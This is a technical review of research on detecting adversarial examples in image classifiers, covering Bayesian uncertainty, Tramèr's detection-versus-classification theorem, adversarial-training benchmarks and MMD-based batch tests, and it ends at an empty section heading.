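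If a network has zero loss on every natural image, moving along the data manifold leaves the loss at zero, so any gradient must point off the manifold. The training data do not determine how a network behaves off the manifold, and networks that agree on every natural image can have opposite gradients just off it.

For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers (a, b), the correct output is a, and b is zero in all the data. A network that computes a + 5b fits perfectly, and so does one that computes a − 5b. Setting b to 0.1 raises the first network's output by 0.5 and lowers the second's by 0.5. If the posterior gives them equal weight, their average is a, whatever b is. The gradient of the average with respect to b is therefore zero, so an attacker who follows it won't change b.

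However, the two networks disagree by 1 when b is 0.1, and a detector measures disagreement. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) note that the off-manifold gradient averages to zero but generally has nonzero variance. An ideal Bayesian network might therefore keep the right label and also show high epistemic uncertainty. Neither paper tested a detector, though Carbone and colleagues thought uncertainty might be a promising sign of attack in real networks.

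The 2020 argument assumes unlimited data, an unlimited number of units, training that reaches zero loss, the exact posterior, and a prior that favours none of the networks that fit. Even under these assumptions, it shows only that every network has a partner with the opposite gradient. For the gradients to cancel, the posterior must also give networks with opposite gradients equal total weight, which the argument doesn't show. Carbone and colleagues presented the cancellation as a theorem in 2020, but in a 2022 paper the same group called it a conjecture and said the new work proved it.

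The new proof uses the fact that infinitely wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes. It shows that the off-manifold gradient cancels for a training set of any size, but only if the data manifold is flat. On a flat manifold, the average of two data points is another possible data point, and Smith and Gal's pixel blends showed that this is not true of digits. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that the result should hold approximately on a curved manifold if only nearby training images influence each prediction, but they do not prove it.

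Real networks have finite width and approximate posteriors. Carbone and colleagues say that their limit is "never realised in practice", and that no rigorous test shows how close a given network comes to it. A tiny gradient can still guide FGSM, which uses only its sign. Even where the gradient at an image is zero, a nearby image may still be misclassified, though an attacker can't find it by following the gradient from that point.

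The cancellation did appear in a small artificial problem. With data on a straight line in two dimensions and 512 hidden units, the average gradient off the line was 0.013 for an HMC network and 0.123 for an ordinary one. The gradient shrank further as the networks got wider, though not with every increase in width.

On MNIST, Carbone and colleagues limited the change to 0.1 per pixel. Their HMC network correctly labelled 96% of FGSM images and 97% of PGD images, but only 85% of images with random changes of the same size. They took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. But an attack that fools a network less often than random changes do is also a sign of gradient masking. The random changes also show that changes within the 0.1 limit could produce wrong labels.

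Bortolussi and colleagues reported less extreme results at the same limit. PGD failed on 86% of the digits with HMC, 51% with mean-field variational inference and 33% with an ordinary network. An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients also worked less well on the Bayesian networks. As the hypothesis predicts, robustness increased with the accuracy of the posterior, but these results concern predicted labels, not detection.

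### Early tests of Bayesian uncertainty

The early evidence on detection came mostly from weak attacks. Rawat and colleagues concluded from their FGSM tests that Bayesian networks could be considered for detecting adversarial examples. Uncertainty rose in the three kinds of network they tested that didn't use dropout, so the rise isn't peculiar to dropout. But it also rose in their dropout network, so the experiment gives no reason to think that better inference would improve detection.

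Gaussian processes offer a test of Bayesian uncertainty without dropout. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) rejected any input whose predicted mean or variance under a Gaussian process fell outside the range for 95% of harmless inputs. This worked quite well on spam e-mail, except against Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Results were mixed for telling 1s from 9s, and poor for telling 3s from 8s and for malware. None of the attacks was designed to evade the threshold.

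A year later, in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, much the same team (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tried to alter inputs so that a Gaussian process would give the wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.95 and no more uncertainty than it had about the original. They used spam and four pairs of image classes, two of them from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They fooled the Gaussian process every time, although its confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Most of the altered pictures looked much like the originals.

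Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no additional change to the images. For 3s and 8s, the average change was 0.029 when the attacker aimed only for high confidence and 0.030 when they also limited uncertainty. For 1s and 9s, the two averages were equal.

Grosse and colleagues then tested these inputs on Bayesian neural networks that had not been used to make them. The networks often misclassified the inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty, which would mislead a detector that relied on uncertainty. When the researchers instead used images from Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network, the Bayesian networks' uncertainty was useful for detection, because it was low for images they classified correctly and high for those they got wrong.

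These were small two-class problems, and the researchers tuned the Gaussian process on only 750 examples. More data might have closed some of the gaps. Still, the result casts some doubt on the hypothesis, because a Bayesian neural network is supposed to approach a Gaussian process as it gets wider.

### Errors in the earlier experiments

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several of the encouraging results: Smith and Gal's work on detection, the work on labels by Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues, and a 2021 defence by Zhang and colleagues that adds a penalty during training. In every case they found mistakes that made the networks look more secure than they were.

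One mistake appeared in all of them. A Bayesian neural network averages the softmax outputs of many networks, so it already outputs probabilities. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax itself. Unless the researcher removes that step, it turns probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) into about (0.73, 0.27). This flattened output gives the attack a poor signal about how to change the input.

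Smith and Gal's code had two further errors. They had left batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs, in training mode, where it uses the average and spread of the images in the current batch. Because they ran clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, those statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to. They had also clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This erased most of the content and made the noisy images nearly alike, with very low epistemic uncertainty.

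The noisy images counted as harmless, so this helped the detector a great deal. Suppose that half the harmless images are noisy and all of these have almost no uncertainty. A detector that can't tell attacked photographs from clean ones would still rank every attacked photograph above every noisy one. Its ROC-AUC would be 0.75, the average of 1 for the noisy images and 0.5 for the clean ones. Smith and Gal's best reported score for mutual information was 0.728. The closeness may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much such an error can raise the score.

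After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, mutual information detected attacks no better than chance and had no advantage over entropy. With stronger attacks, a detector using either measure tended to reject clean photographs before attacked ones.

The code for Carbone's experiments had a different problem. The networks produced such large logits that the computer rounded many gradients to zero. The attack also averaged the gradients of separate networks, where Feng and colleagues recommend taking the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. The corrected tests on MNIST gave these accuracies:

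| Network | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Mean-field variational | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Carbone and colleagues allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel, while Feng and colleagues appear to have allowed 0.3. Part of the drop probably comes from the larger limit. But the coding errors are real, and they explain why random changes had outperformed the attacks. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem about cancelling gradients, but they argue that the experiments did not demonstrate it, since many of the zeros came from rounding.

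Zhang's defence started with a lower accuracy. At a limit of 0.3, its accuracy under PGD fell from 3.6% to almost zero once the attack targeted the averaged prediction and used a sensible step size.

### New tests with four kinds of inference

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with dropout, mean-field variational inference, function-space variational inference and HMC. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network and ResNet-18. HMC was too slow for anything but the small network, which has about 100,000 weights, so they report no HMC results for CIFAR-10.

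The attackers knew everything about the network. PGD reduced accuracy to less than 7% for every kind of inference on every dataset, about the same as for ordinary networks. The Bayesian networks showed no significant advantage against smaller changes to the inputs either.

For detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results. Suppose the network labels all the clean images correctly and all the attacked ones wrongly. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first and averages about 85%. Rejecting at random gives 50%. A detector that rejects every clean image first gets about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give the two extremes as 87.5% and 12.5%, which treats a curve as a straight line.)

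They tried PGD aimed only at the label, and a version that also aimed to lower uncertainty:

| Inference | MNIST, label only | MNIST, both | Fashion-MNIST, label only | Fashion-MNIST, both | CIFAR-10, label only | CIFAR-10, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | – | – |
| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Mean-field | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
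| Function-space | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The more damaging finding is that, in most cases, the networks were more certain about attacked images than about clean ones even when the attacker targeted only the label and ignored the detector. Feinman's detector had the same problem with BIM-B on CIFAR-10, and here it also affects methods that approximate the posterior more carefully. FGSM was much easier to detect, with scores between 62% and 89%, which fits what Rawat and colleagues saw.

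HMC did clearly better than the other methods, so the hypothesis is partly right. On MNIST, HMC stayed above chance even when the attacker targeted its uncertainty, so Feng and colleagues overstate its failure when they write that all the methods come close to the worst possible score. On Fashion-MNIST, a slightly harder dataset, it was worse than chance. Switching from dropout to function-space inference did not consistently improve detection. Nobody knows how HMC would do on a large network, since running it there would take a supercomputer.

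One objection to these tests is that they rank images by predictive entropy instead of mutual information, the measure Smith and Gal recommended. Feng and colleagues chose entropy because they had found no advantage for mutual information when they re-ran the cats-and-dogs experiment, but that experiment used only dropout. Mutual information might still help somewhat with HMC, but it couldn't help much against an attacker who drives the entropy close to zero, since that forces mutual information down too.

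An attacker can also stop Bayesian networks from rejecting unfamiliar pictures. Without an attack, all four kinds of network trained on digits rejected pictures of clothing almost perfectly, with scores of about 84%. When Feng and colleagues altered the clothing pictures to lower the network's uncertainty, the score fell to 47% for HMC and to between 15% and 20% for the others. At a score of about 15%, the network rejects nearly all the digits and accepts the clothing.

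### Attacks on uncertainty and new Bayesian defences

Attackers may want to change a model's uncertainty without changing its answer. In medicine or finance, a forecast with a falsely narrow range could lead someone to take a risk they would otherwise avoid. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed two kinds of attack for this purpose. One moves a single quantity, such as the average prediction or the entropy, towards a value the attacker chooses. The other tries to reshape the whole distribution of predictions.

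The attacks work on models that predict numbers as well as on classifiers. They need only samples from the model's predictions, so they also apply where the posterior is approximate. Arce and colleagues report that the attacks were notably effective at changing uncertainty. An attacker who can choose the level of uncertainty could evade a detector that flags unusually low values as well as high ones, which Malinin and Gales had suggested as a remedy. The attacker could also raise uncertainty on harmless inputs to cause false alarms.

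The same three researchers proposed a defence later that year in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025). They treat the attacker as another source of uncertainty, described by a probability distribution over the altered inputs that a given clean input might become.

A version for use after training calculates how likely the attacker would have been to produce the input it receives from each possible original, then averages the predictions for the originals, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are a 3, which the attacker would turn into the observed image with probability 0.03, and an 8, with probability 0.01. The 3 then gets three quarters of the weight. For real images, the simplest way to do this requires keeping the entire training set. It also requires a formula for the attacker's probabilities, which most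 realistic attacks do not have.

Arce and colleagues therefore turned to a version applied during training. It assumes that each training label belongs to some altered copy of the image, and it averages over the copies an attacker might make. Adversarial training is the special case that uses only the worst copy and a single set of weights.

Earlier attempts to combine adversarial training with Bayesian networks had theoretical problems. Feng and colleagues objected that replacing training images with adversarial ones changes the objective, so the result no longer approximates the original model's posterior. Arce and colleagues proved that another method, from 2018, relied on probabilities that no single posterior could produce. Their own method avoids this by including the attacker in the model from the start, so it has a proper posterior, though for a different model.

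This defence is meant to make predictions on altered inputs reliable, not to flag those inputs. How well it works depends on how closely the assumed distribution resembles real attacks. Arce and colleagues report that training against a range of possible attacks also gave some protection against kinds not included in the training.

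## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

Each detector discussed so far failed, usually to an attack designed to defeat it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to expect this. Anyone with a detector that withstands every attack within some distance could use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack within half that distance. The proof holds for any signal the detector uses, including density, dropout variance and exact Bayesian uncertainty. Researchers have struggled for years to build robust classifiers, so claims of robust detection deserve similar suspicion.

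### Robust risk

For an ordinary classifier f, the robust risk at distance ε is the share of images for which at least one version within ε gets a wrong label:

R(ε) = E[ max 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ], over all x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its true label, x̂ is an altered version of x, and d is a distance such as L2 or L∞. The term 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over images. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk.

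Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either returns a label or rejects the input. The system fails on an image if it rejects or mislabels the original, or if it gives a wrong label to any altered version within ε of it. Rejecting an altered version counts as a success, but rejecting the original has to count as a failure because otherwise a system that rejected everything would score perfectly.

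Suppose a system rejects 4 of 100 original images and mislabels 6. For 20 of the other 90, an attacker can find an altered version that the system accepts and mislabels. The robust risk with rejection is then 30%, and the robust accuracy is 70%.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that one can turn a detector with robust risk β at distance ε into a classifier, with no option to reject, whose robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β. The classifier's error rate on unaltered images is no higher than the detector's.

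To label an image x̂, the new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. If it finds none, it guesses a label.

To see why this works, take an original x on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search will find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image, x′, but by the triangle inequality

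d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector rejects any misclassified image within ε of x, so the label of x′ must be correct. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers, with one original at 0 in class A and another at 6 in class B. The detector labels numbers from −1 to 1 as A and numbers from 5 to 7 as B, and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 4, because moving either original by up to 4 never reaches the other class's region. The classifier searches within 2 of its input for numbers the detector accepts. If an attacker moves 0 to 2, the classifier searches from 0 to 4, finds accepted numbers only between 0 and 1, and correctly answers A. If the attacker could move 0 to 3.5, the classifier would search from 1.5 to 5.5, find only accepted numbers labelled B, and answer incorrectly, which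 is why its guarantee covers only half the detector's distance.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. A simple code sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver can detect the error because the bits no longer match. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword. After two flips, 000 might become 011, which is nearer to 111. In the theorem, the original images correspond to codewords and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

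The search makes the classifier too slow to use. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 brightness levels in either direction, each has up to 9 possible settings, and the number of candidate images has more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted images.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 yields a detector with robust risk at most β at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If it accepts an altered image x̂, within ε of the original x, with a wrong label, then every image within ε/2 of x̂ has that wrong label, including the one halfway between x̂ and x. The halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x.

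This direction lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects unaltered images near a class boundary. Its accuracy on unaltered images equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

Rejecting inputs is still somewhat useful because of the factor of two. The CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. The converse reduction turns this classifier into a slow detector with a robust accuracy of 59% at 20/255, whereas the classifier alone could have at most 44% at that distance. However, the detector correctly labels only 59% of unaltered pictures.

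Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the limit succeeds, fit the factor of two closely. Tramèr cites a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. When the distances are doubled, the classifier has 33% at 8/255 and the detector has 32% at 16/255.

### Adversarial training as the standard of comparison

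To judge whether a detector's implied classifier is believable, one needs to know how robust real classifiers are. The best ones use adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had first tried with FGSM. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal as

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], over all δ within ε

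where θ is the network's weights, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. At each training step, a short attack, commonly 10 steps of PGD, looks for the change that most increases the loss on each image. The network then adjusts its weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. With 10 attack steps, each round of training costs about nine times as much as usual.

An early version of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, shows how much adversarial training helps. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. An adversarially trained network published by Madry and colleagues in 2018 had an accuracy of 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under attack. The best accuracy under attack in late 2020 was 65.87%.

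Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to about 74% with a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues then modified leading networks after training in *MeanSparse* (2024), setting each internal feature to its average whenever it was already close to it. This removes some of the variation that an attacker can exploit, and it raised the CIFAR-10 record to 75.28% and the ImageNet record, at 4/255, to 62.12%.

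The 75.28% was still the highest CIFAR-10 figure on the leaderboard when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed it in July 2026. The network that achieved it labels 93.6% of clean images correctly. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for Swin-L, an adversarially trained network, on a sample of 1,000 images. That is practically the same as the record.

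Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr imagines two claims about CIFAR-10: a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a detector with 90% at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% in 2021. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first if computing time is ignored, even though it sounds more modest.

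The example is less striking now because 90% accuracy at 4/255 may no longer be far off. The record network reaches 75.28% at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean images, and its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between the two.

Tramèr applied the same reasoning to 14 published detectors. Most papers did not report robust risk with rejection, so Tramèr estimated an upper limit on it by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. This sum can count an image twice, so a paper's claim may be stronger than the estimate. For instance, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, proposed a detector with rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which add up to 44% and leave a robust accuracy of at least 56%.

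For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any Tramèr knew of. The exceptions were detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The survey also covered an anomaly detector by Miller and colleagues and one by Hendrycks and Gimpel. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Dataset | Limit ε | Robust accuracy with rejection, as claimed | Best classifier at ε/2 |
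|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman (density and dropout) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Ma (LID) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee (Mahalanobis distance) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
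| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Feinman's detector is the one in the survey that uses dropout uncertainty. It also uses a density signal, which, like Ma's LID and Lee's Mahalanobis distance, compares an image's features with those of training images. Feinman's result exceeds the state of the art by only 7 points, much less than most of the others do. But Carlini and Wagner had already evaded the dropout signal on CIFAR-10 with an average L2 change of 1.1, well within the limit of 2.7.

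Lee's result would still be a breakthrough today. It implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 10/255, whereas the current record is 75.28% at the easier limit of 8/255.

One claim in the survey cannot be right for any detector. Raghuram and colleagues reported good detection on MNIST against informed attackers with an L2 limit of 8.9. This limit is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8. No detector can flag that 8 as an attack without also flagging the same image when it is harmless, so the attack in their test must have been far from the strongest possible.

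Most of the 14 papers tested only a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr reads their results as estimates of the worst case. This is somewhat unfair to researchers who never claimed to stop every attack, such as Feinman and colleagues, but it is reasonable for anyone who wants to use the published figures as a measure of security.

The same check gives no reason to doubt the results for the verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far proposed in 2026. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 57.2% of attacks evaded it, so its robust accuracy was at most about 43%. Classifiers already achieve much higher robust accuracy at 4/255.

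### Whether computing time buys robustness

A detector's impressive results, if correct, would imply only that a very slow classifier can be very robust. Tramèr doubts that more computation would help much, because the shortage seems to be of data. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task with bell-curve data, a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, however much computing power it has. Adversarial training can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so its failures occur on new images.

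Later work on training supports this view only in part. Bartoldson and colleagues improved robustness by increasing computing power and synthetic data together, but with sharply diminishing returns. They predict that accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 will level off near 90%. They found that people also score about 90%, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

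The classifier in Tramèr's theorem uses its extra computing time after it receives an image, not during training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini often resisted attacks better when they had more time to reason, without any adversarial training for the tasks. Altered images were harder to resist, and extra time alone seems to help little against them. According to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, more reasoning reduced the success rate of one set of image attacks on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. In their own experiments, extra computing time helped mainly when adversarial training had already made the model fairly robust.

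Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied attackers and defenders with limited resources in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. They proved that, under their definitions, defending by detection and defending by giving correct answers are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks, which have many correct answers for each input. In a later version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss constructed a generative task where computing after the input arrives makes a defence provably stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task, so it shows that Tramèr's premise can fail, but not that it fails for photographs.

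### Attacks and defences outside the theorem

A detector can still be useful against attackers who do not know about it. Tramèr's proof requires the detector to be right about every image within ε, because the search might reach any of them. If a detector catches every FGSM and BIM image but accepts some other altered image with a wrong label, the search could return that image, and the new classifier would be wrong. Good results against a few known attacks therefore do not imply robust classification, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt them. The same is true of results against attackers with little computing power or limited access to the network.

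The theorem also requires the distance between images to satisfy the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks with printed patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. If one small patch changes the top left corner of a picture and another changes the bottom right, a single patch covering both changes would have to be almost as large as the picture. The combined change is therefore much larger than the sum of the two small ones.

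Robust risk also ignores one benefit of detection, since it counts labeling an altered image correctly and rejecting it as equally good. The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) argues that in high-stakes settings, knowing that an attack is under way matters even if the classifier labels the image correctly. Raghuram and colleagues suggest passing suspicious inputs to an expert.

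The theorem concerns a fixed detector that judges each input separately. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, let the defender adapt the network to the unlabelled test images, including any the attacker had altered, before labelling or rejecting them. They used Tramèr's converse to design a rule that rejects an image if a small change to it would change its label. Their practical version reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they cite.

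## Testing groups of inputs for signs of attack

Tramèr's theorem applies to detectors that judge each input separately. A company that runs a classifier usually receives many inputs, so it can also test whether the last 50 queries, taken together, look like a sample of ordinary images. Fifty images that are all slightly odd in the same way are much better evidence of an attack than one such image.

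The defender keeps a reference set of clean images and compares each new batch with it. If the comparison raises an alarm, the defender can slow down the sender's traffic, run a detector that needs more computation or ask a person to look at the batch. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that a company paying people to label images could also use such a test to check whether an annotator working for a competitor has slipped adversarial examples into the data.

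### The permutation test

A two-sample test assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, then calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be.

Suppose a single number describes each image. Three clean images score 1, 2 and 3, and three queries score 7, 8 and 9, so the averages differ by 6. If the queries are ordinary images, all 20 ways of choosing which three of the six scores belong to the queries are equally likely. Only two of them, the actual split and the one that swaps the two sets, give a difference of 6. A difference this large would arise by chance 10% of the time, which is too often to count as evidence at the usual 5% level. With four clean images scoring 1 to 4 and four queries scoring 7 to 10, the probability is 2 in 70, or 2.9%, and the test raises an alarm.

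Larger sets have too many splits to list, so the test shuffles the images at random. With 100 shuffles and a 5% level, it raises an alarm if at most four of the shuffled differences are as large as the observed one. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches, whichever measure of difference the test uses, as long as the clean queries are independent and come from the same distribution as the reference set. Feinman's detector has no such guarantee, but even with it, a system that tests 1,000 clean batches a day could raise 50 false alarms daily.

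The choice of statistic determines how many attacks the test detects. Statisticians call this detection rate the test's power.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common choice of statistic. It needs a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two images are, such as the bell-shaped function in Feinman's density estimate:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

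The first average is over pairs of clean images, the second over pairs of queries, and the third over pairs with one of each. If the averages are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, MMD² is 0.6. If all three are 0.8, it is 0. A kernel implicitly maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space, and MMD is the distance between the two sets' average points. With a suitable kernel, the true distance between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, so MMD can in principle detect any difference, given enough images.

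In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) proposed using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to detect adversarial examples, and reported that it could do so with confidence even on small sets. Carlini and Wagner then repeated the test with their own attack. They found no significant difference between clean and adversarial images with 100 images from MNIST, or even with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, although the adversarial images were not designed to evade the test. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without substantial modification.

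### Features from the classifier

Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and then modified the test. They argued that earlier researchers had used a kernel that compares images poorly, had not tuned its bandwidth, and had wrongly assumed that adversarial images are independent of one another.

Their test, SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD), uses the kernel

k(x, y) = [(1 − c) · s(x, y) + c] · q(x, y)

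Here q compares the images' pixels, s compares their features in a late layer of the classifier, and c is a number between 0 and 1. An attack that barely changes the pixels still has to change these features, because the classifier computes its label from them. SAMMD sets c and the two bandwidths to make the estimated MMD² as large as possible relative to its random variation. It sets them using one part of the data and runs the test on the rest, so the defender needs extra queries from the same source.

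Images in a group may not be independent if an attacker makes several adversarial versions of one picture. An ordinary permutation test then treats four near-copies as four separate pieces of evidence and can raise too many alarms. Gao and colleagues instead used the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each image's contribution by a random number that can be correlated between neighbouring images. But at the setting they chose, this correlation is below 0.01, so the method allowed for hardly any dependence. The dependence they measured was also slight, at most about 14% higher than among natural images.

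SAMMD had the highest detection rate of the valid tests compared against all six attacks, on batches of 500 images at an ε of about 8/255. Versions of MMD that used the LID and Mahalanobis features from earlier detectors flagged far too many clean batches.

They then tested SAMMD against an informed attacker. Images made only to evade the test fooled the classifier 89.08% of the time, while images made to evade the test and fool the classifier fooled it only 61.34% of the time. SAMMD still detected both kinds. Adding the goal of fooling the classifier should not make an attack worse at it, so the search for these images probably worked badly. The attack also targeted a simplified test with fixed settings. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence that SAMMD resists informed attackers.

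### Spread and instability

SAMMD needs large batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measured its detection rate at 91.43% with 100 adversarial images, 78.21% with 50 and 59.30% with 20. They attribute the drop to MMD's focus on averages. For example, if clean features lie at −1 and 1 and adversarial ones at −3 and 3, both sets average 0, but the adversarial set is three times as spread out.

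Their own test, USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection), combines two new statistics. The first, variance discrepancy (VD), compares the spread of the features in each set:

V = average k(x, x) − average k(x, x′), VD = (V_clean − V_query)²

The first average compares each image with itself, and the second compares different images. With a Gaussian kernel, an image's similarity to itself is 1, so the spread is 1 minus the second average. If the average similarity is 0.8 between pairs of clean images and 0.6 between pairs of queries, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.4, and VD is the squared difference, 0.04. Because the difference is squared, an unusually narrow spread counts as much as an unusually wide one.

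MMD is somewhat sensitive to spread. With this kernel, any change in V also moves the average point in the kernel's space, so the true MMD becomes positive. But an MMD estimated from 10 or 50 images varies a good deal by chance, and this variation can hide a small change.

The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how unstable the features are under noise. The defender adds faint random noise to each image 200 times, with a standard deviation of one brightness level, and records the features each time. From these it computes a covariance matrix:

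Σₓ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (f(x + δₖ) − f̄)(f(x + δₖ) − f̄)ᵀ

Here f gives the features, δₖ is the noise on run k, f̄ is the average of the K results, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix records how much each feature varies across runs and which features vary together. PCD is the squared MMD between the clean and query sets of matrices. An MMD on the original features can't detect this instability, because it computes each image's features only once, without added noise.

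USAD puts both statistics in a vector t and computes tᵀS⁻¹t, where S is their covariance matrix when both sets of inputs are clean. If the statistics are uncorrelated, this is the sum of their squares, each divided by its variance. USAD then sets the threshold with a permutation test.

Zhou and colleagues checked the two statistics, VD and PCD, on artificial data. When they spread the queries out without moving them closer to the class boundary, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the queries towards the boundary without changing their spread, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD barely changed.

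The two statistics resemble Feinman's signals but measure different things. Density and VD both use distances between features in the last hidden layer. Density compares one image with training images of its predicted class, while VD compares the queries with one another and ignores their labels. A tight cluster of queries far from all clean images would have low density but might have an ordinary spread, so VD could miss it.

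PCD is closer to dropout variance, since both repeat a random computation and measure how much the result changes, but PCD changes the image instead of the network. It also uses features instead of softmax probabilities, so it does not automatically shrink when an attack makes the network very confident. Neither of USAD's statistics estimates how many different networks would fit the training data, which was the subject of Feinman's Bayesian argument, so good results for USAD do not show that dropout uncertainty works.

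### Detection with small batches

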